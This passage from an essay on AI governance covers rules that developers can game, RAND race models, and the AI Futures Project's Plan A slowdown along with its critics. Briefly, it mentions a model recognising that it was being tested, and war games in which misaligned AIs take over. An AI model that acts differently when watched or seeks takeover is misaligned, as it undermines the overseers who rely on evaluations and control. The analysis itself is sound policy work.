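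An AI developer would have a similar reason to hurry if it knew that a freeze on training or research was close. The nearest documented case again involves chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia, partly because they feared tighter export controls, which came two months later. An expected freeze could therefore make developers race faster just before it starts, particularly if they are allowed to keep whatever they have finished by then.

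### A weak rule on one part of the supply chain

A limit can also change the behaviour of companies it does not apply to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The developer brings safety to a level *β*₀, and the specialist raises it to *β*₁. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, revenue equals *β*₁, the developer's work costs *β*₀² and the specialist's costs (*β*₁ − *β*₀)².

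Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, just below the current level. The developer now knows that the specialist will reach 0.49 on its own if it has to, so the developer does no safety work. The product's safety level falls to 0.49, and the specialist pays for all the safety work.

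The paper uses the floor of 0.49 as its example. With an equal split, the same formulas show that any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and that the lowest floors in this range lower it the most.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
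| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A high floor on the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. With well-chosen floors on both companies, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more. They could not achieve this by promising each other the same safety levels, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The developer would then be worse off than if neither had promised anything.

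Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split between the developer and the specialist in which neither takes everything, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The proof covers quadratic costs and products that differ only in safety, but their simulations show the same effect when performance matters too. Their analysis also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer omits. That is doubtful for an AI model with hidden dangerous tendencies, and if the specialist can't compensate, the developer's withdrawal would do more damage than they calculated. There is no documented case of an AI developer cutting its safety work because a rule had shifted the duty to its customers.

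### Making a limit harder to game

The bank evidence supports measuring over a period instead of on one day. If a bank cuts its derivatives by 20 per cent for the last five of 250 trading days, its year-end figure falls by 20 per cent but its yearly average falls by only 0.4 per cent. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages of daily or monthly values for several indicators in the capital rule for the largest banks. To limit the cost, it chose daily averages mostly where banks already keep daily records. An AI regulator could likewise limit the computing power a developer uses for research over a quarter, but it would need continuous records that companies and governments may not want to share.

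The Federal Reserve also wants to replace large steps with small ones. Every 100 points on its scale now add half a percentage point to the capital requirement, so a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs $5 billion less capital if it drops just below a threshold. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) describes the new steps as a tenth of a percentage point each, or $1 billion for the same bank. If the overall slope stays the same, there would be five times as many steps, so more banks would be close to one. Small steps therefore spread a weaker temptation across more banks, and help mainly when gaming the measure takes more effort than $1 billion would justify. Reopening a rule can also loosen it. Jones Day reports that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent under the whole package.

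If AI rules imposed consequences gradually, developers would have less reason to stop just short of a threshold or to rush ahead before a freeze. The drawback is that a developer may accept a small consequence and carry on. Prompt corrective action starts with small steps and ends with closing the bank. An AI rule would probably also need a firm stop, far enough from the first step that developers who reach that step don't start rushing toward the stop.

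Using several measures makes it harder to satisfy a rule by changing one number. A developer that trimmed its training compute would still have to pass tests of what the model can do. But one limit can make the buffer above another unusable. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets, which count as $400 million after risk weighting. It needs $34 million of capital to meet a minimum of 6 per cent and a buffer of 2.5 per cent. If it must also hold capital equal to 4 per cent of all its assets, it needs $40 million, so it can never use the buffer without breaching the 4 per cent requirement. The Basel Committee warns that this may happen to some banks.

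Unannounced checks have the weakest direct support, because none of these bank studies tested them. The argument for them is mainly arithmetic. If a developer exceeds a limit on 100 of 250 working days but never on the reporting date, a check scheduled for that date will always miss it, while four checks on random days have an 87 per cent chance of catching it. Inspectors would need permanent access, and the company would have to trust them with whatever they saw. Surprising the company may not be enough, because the model may still detect the test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and said so.

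## The case for aiming at an end state

A limit works only while someone enforces it, and companies always have reasons to work around it. If nobody has decided where the competition should end, governments may have to keep enforcing the limit for generations. The alternative is to choose an end state, such as a lasting treaty or AI systems that people have good reason to trust, and to use limits only until it is reached.

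### How small yearly risks add up

Suppose an industry has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its safe region each year, whatever happened before. The chance that it leaves within *n* years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 40 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 100. In the earlier model of five developers, where the industry crosses its boundary after 28 years on average, the chance of a crossing within 50 years is 84 per cent.

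Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would have the United States and China slow AI development until about 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten why the slowdown needs an end. Treaties lapse, as New START did. Inspectors would probably miss about 1.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and a secret project using them might reach an intelligence explosion after more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a university's computers train dangerous models, so governments could no longer verify a ban. A longer wait also increases the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped to prevent.

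The 40 and 63 per cent figures hold only if the yearly risk never changes. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance of ever leaving the region is only about 14 per cent. Leaving also doesn't have to end in disaster, because the margin gives regulators time to push the industry back inside. If one departure in five ends in disaster, a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaving gives a risk of disaster of just under 10 per cent over 50 years. But most of Alexander's reasons suggest that the yearly risk would rise. An end state has a yearly risk of failure too, so aiming for one helps only if that risk is lower.

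### What a limit leaves undecided

Slowing AI delays medicines and reduces profits, and people probably accept both more readily if they know what the delay is for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives some evidence in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project has run about ten war games that start with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players cut the computing power for AI development but could not see how developers used the rest. Safety research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

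Ten games, run by the people who wrote the plan, are weak evidence about real politics. They also support a narrower conclusion, that governments must use the extra time a limit gives them. A government can do that by promising to keep the limit until safety research meets a stated test, without deciding what the industry should finally look like. Describing an end state in detail can even reduce support for a plan. Kokotajlo says that Plan A's ending, in which humanity changes radically and spreads into space, frightened many readers.

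One clear advantage of detail, though, is that it makes a plan's flaws easier to find. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works through what carrying them out would involve. The most damaging criticism of Plan A, about its growing stock of computing power, was possible only because the plan gave a figure for each year.

A limit on dangerous AI also does not settle who ends up with power and money. In one of the Plan A games, the AIs did what their owners wanted, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. MacAskill's *Better Futures* distinguishes avoiding near-term catastrophes from making the future better in other ways. A regulator can add dictatorship to the list of forbidden states, but an intolerable distribution of income is much harder to specify. Plan A has to address income because AI leaves only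 8 per cent of Americans with paid work by 2036 or 2037. It gives everyone a share of the proceeds, which grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

People who disagree about what makes a good society may also disagree about what counts as a disaster, though the case for limits often assumes they won't. In the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, readers debated the plan's rules for settling space, which forbid slavery and torture. They disagreed about whether those bans were enough, whether anyone could define a ban on brainwashing, and whether leaving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists would be a terrible loss. One of the plan's authors replied that people should mostly leave such questions to advanced AIs, but admitted that it may be hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy.

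Disagreement of this kind shrinks the safe region. If a treaty forbids every situation that any government considers a disaster, each new objection removes part of the region, and the viability kernel may end up empty. If it forbids only what all governments consider a disaster, some will have to accept outcomes they dread. Choosing a target is harder, though, because the treaty would have to name one final balance of power. The US government may dread Chinese dominance and the Chinese government American dominance, but a treaty that only sets limits can rule out both and allow many balances between them.

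### RAND's models of a race between two countries

The research organisation RAND has twice modelled the race as a game between countries and looked for its equilibria. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each of two countries chooses either careful or accelerated development. Exactly one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

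Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If its rival is already accelerating, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so it always does better by accelerating too. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The first term is then 20. If *c* is 15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and expect 45 each, though they could have had 60 each if both had been careful. If *c* is 25, careful development by both is an equilibrium, but so is a race, so each country will be careful only if it trusts the other to be.

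Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If AI products earn the same in the meantime whatever the countries do, their formulas simplify, and the threat works when

*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

With *c* at 15, the countries can then cooperate as long as the chance of AGI in the next round is below 75 per cent, even though they could not in the one-round game. A country that breaks the agreement gets its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but it faces the extra danger no matter when AGI arrives. A round lasts as long as the rival needs to notice and respond. If AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year, the countries can still cooperate if the rival takes up to about 3.9 years. With a larger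 prize or a smaller *c*, the rival has to respond faster.

Abraham and colleagues recommend that the United States and China develop a shared view of the risks and find ways to verify each other's commitments. They acknowledge that real countries differ in strength and information, and that two accelerating countries may be more dangerous than one. The threat is fragile, like Fudenberg and Koh's, because one lapse starts a permanent race.

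Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, presents a model in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make this worse. Cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading becomes possible only when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. However, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that threats to attack a rival's AI programme are not credible.

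These models help identify an end state that countries would have no reason to leave, but they don't identify a safe way to reach it. The earlier results on learning in games showed that an equilibrium may exist without players ever reaching it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published Plan A as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's aim as slowing things down enough for the world to be ready for superintelligence. Plan A's scenario starts in a world that would otherwise have had superintelligence by 2030.

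| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and AI development stops for about six months while they set up verification |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops at the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of AIs at that level work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

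Developers would have to publish everything about how they train their models, which should help safety research and let companies in other countries catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies. If researchers had not solved alignment by 2040, the pause would continue.

Plan A has both a boundary, the ceiling on capability, and a target, the transfer of authority to trustworthy AIs. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the scenario makes the handover look likely to go well, while the scenario's writers avoid saying that it would be wise. They put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at between 5 and 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. The most likely cause is that regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI, probably in the first few years, followed by a breakdown of the deal.

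### When the route makes failure worse

Plan A restricts better algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this would make a breakdown of the plan much more dangerous. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

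The plan's safeguard is that each country could destroy the other's new computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival to keep running. Under the earlier inequality for detection and response, governments in 2040 would have to notice and stop a violation within hours. Forethought doubts that they would want to. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. In the 2040 scenario, those losses would reduce China's computing power from a little over half of the American total to a tenth, because the older chips that survive are mostly American.

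How much this matters depends on the risk of disaster without a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 5 per cent if the deal holds and 90 per cent if it breaks down. If the risk without a deal is 50 per cent, Plan A reduces it as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 53 per cent. If the risk without a deal is 10 per cent, the chance of a breakdown has to be below 6 per cent.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping data centre construction and letting algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo would be happy with this version too, but sees drawbacks. Governments can destroy a data centre but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Entirely new kinds of AI are probably riskier than larger copies of familiar ones. A safe method might also need ten times the computing power, which a world with plenty of chips could supply. Forethought replies that governments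 can build data centres later if they hold off now, but will find it very hard to tear them down once they are built. I find no good answer to this in Kokotajlo's case for reversibility, which depends on governments being willing to destroy most of their new industry.

A complete shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, could have the same problem. The plan would let chip factories keep growing slowly, and a reader in the forum discussion objects that development would then restart with far more computing power whenever the shutdown ended. A limit that keeps AI safe for twenty years can therefore leave the world in more danger when it fails.

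### Directions and waystations

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) recommends directions of change instead of choosing an end state. Together the directions form a vector field, which has an arrow at every point, like a wind map. The points are the policies and political views that people already hold, and the arrows show how each should change if superintelligence becomes a serious prospect. The changes concern efficiency, the allocation of benefits, population, and how societies make decisions. For example, a socialist and a libertarian could both move towards giving everyone exposed to the risks of AI a share of its gains, without agreeing on the ideal distribution of wealth.

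Choosing a direction requires less agreement than choosing a target, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A sensible direction can still lead through a disaster, and it doesn't specify how far to go. Directions would keep an industry inside a safe region only if following them never moved it outwards from any point on the boundary.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares this approach to a teenager getting a good education without having a career in mind. He does not want to design another utopia, because past ones look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligence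 would bring many at once and people would need some way to rank them.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. It also includes keeping many futures possible and making good institutions hard to overturn. The last two can conflict, since an institution that nobody can overturn rules out some futures. A society must do more to be a viatopia than to stay inside a safe region. A world that avoided disaster by freezing AI under a permanent dictatorship might stay inside the region but would not be a viatopia.

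RAND has also published a strategy closer to the safe-region approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. They would do this by making the country more resilient, without restricting the pace of AI.

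### Reaching a target without crossing a boundary

Control theory can combine the two aims in a reach-avoid problem, such as landing an aircraft without flying too close to another. Let *T* be the target and *B* the bad states. A policy solves the problem if there is a time *τ* such that

*x*(*τ*) is in *T*, and *x*(*t*) is not in *B* for any *t* from 0 to *τ*.

The guarantee holds only until the system reaches *T*, so a lasting settlement also has to keep the system in *T*, or in some other safe set, afterwards. With that requirement, every state from which a policy can solve the problem is also in the viability kernel of the states outside *B*. The reverse is not true, because some states in the kernel may have no safe route to *T*.

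The two aims conflict for an industry in one of those states. It can hold its position, or accept some danger in order to reach a settlement that would end the yearly risk. Let *h* be the chance of disaster during a year of waiting, *q* the chance of disaster in moving to the settlement now, and *q*′ the same chance a year later. Waiting a year is safer if

*h* + (1 − *h*)*q*′ < *q*.

Suppose *q* is 15 per cent, the same as Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A as a whole. If *h* is 1 per cent, waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces *q* by at least 0.9 percentage points. If *h* is 3.6 per cent, the reduction has to be at least 3.2 points. Waiting is probably the safer choice early on, when researchers are finding many problems they can fix. The case for moving gets stronger once progress slows, or if new data centres make a breakdown more dangerous every year. The rule leaves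 out the benefits people lose by waiting, which also count in favour of moving.

For the next year or two, the two aims mostly call for the same policies. Kokotajlo wants the American government to track AI chips, protect whistleblowers, hire experts who can evaluate models, and limit the share of computing power that companies spend on research, perhaps to 20 per cent. A government would need most of these measures whether it planned to hold a boundary indefinitely or carry out Plan A, and it could adopt all of them before deciding whether to aim at an end state. That decision becomes harder to postpone when companies ask to build the next generation of data centres, because a government would approve them if it planned to use them for safety research but refuse if it worried mainly about someone breaking an agreement.
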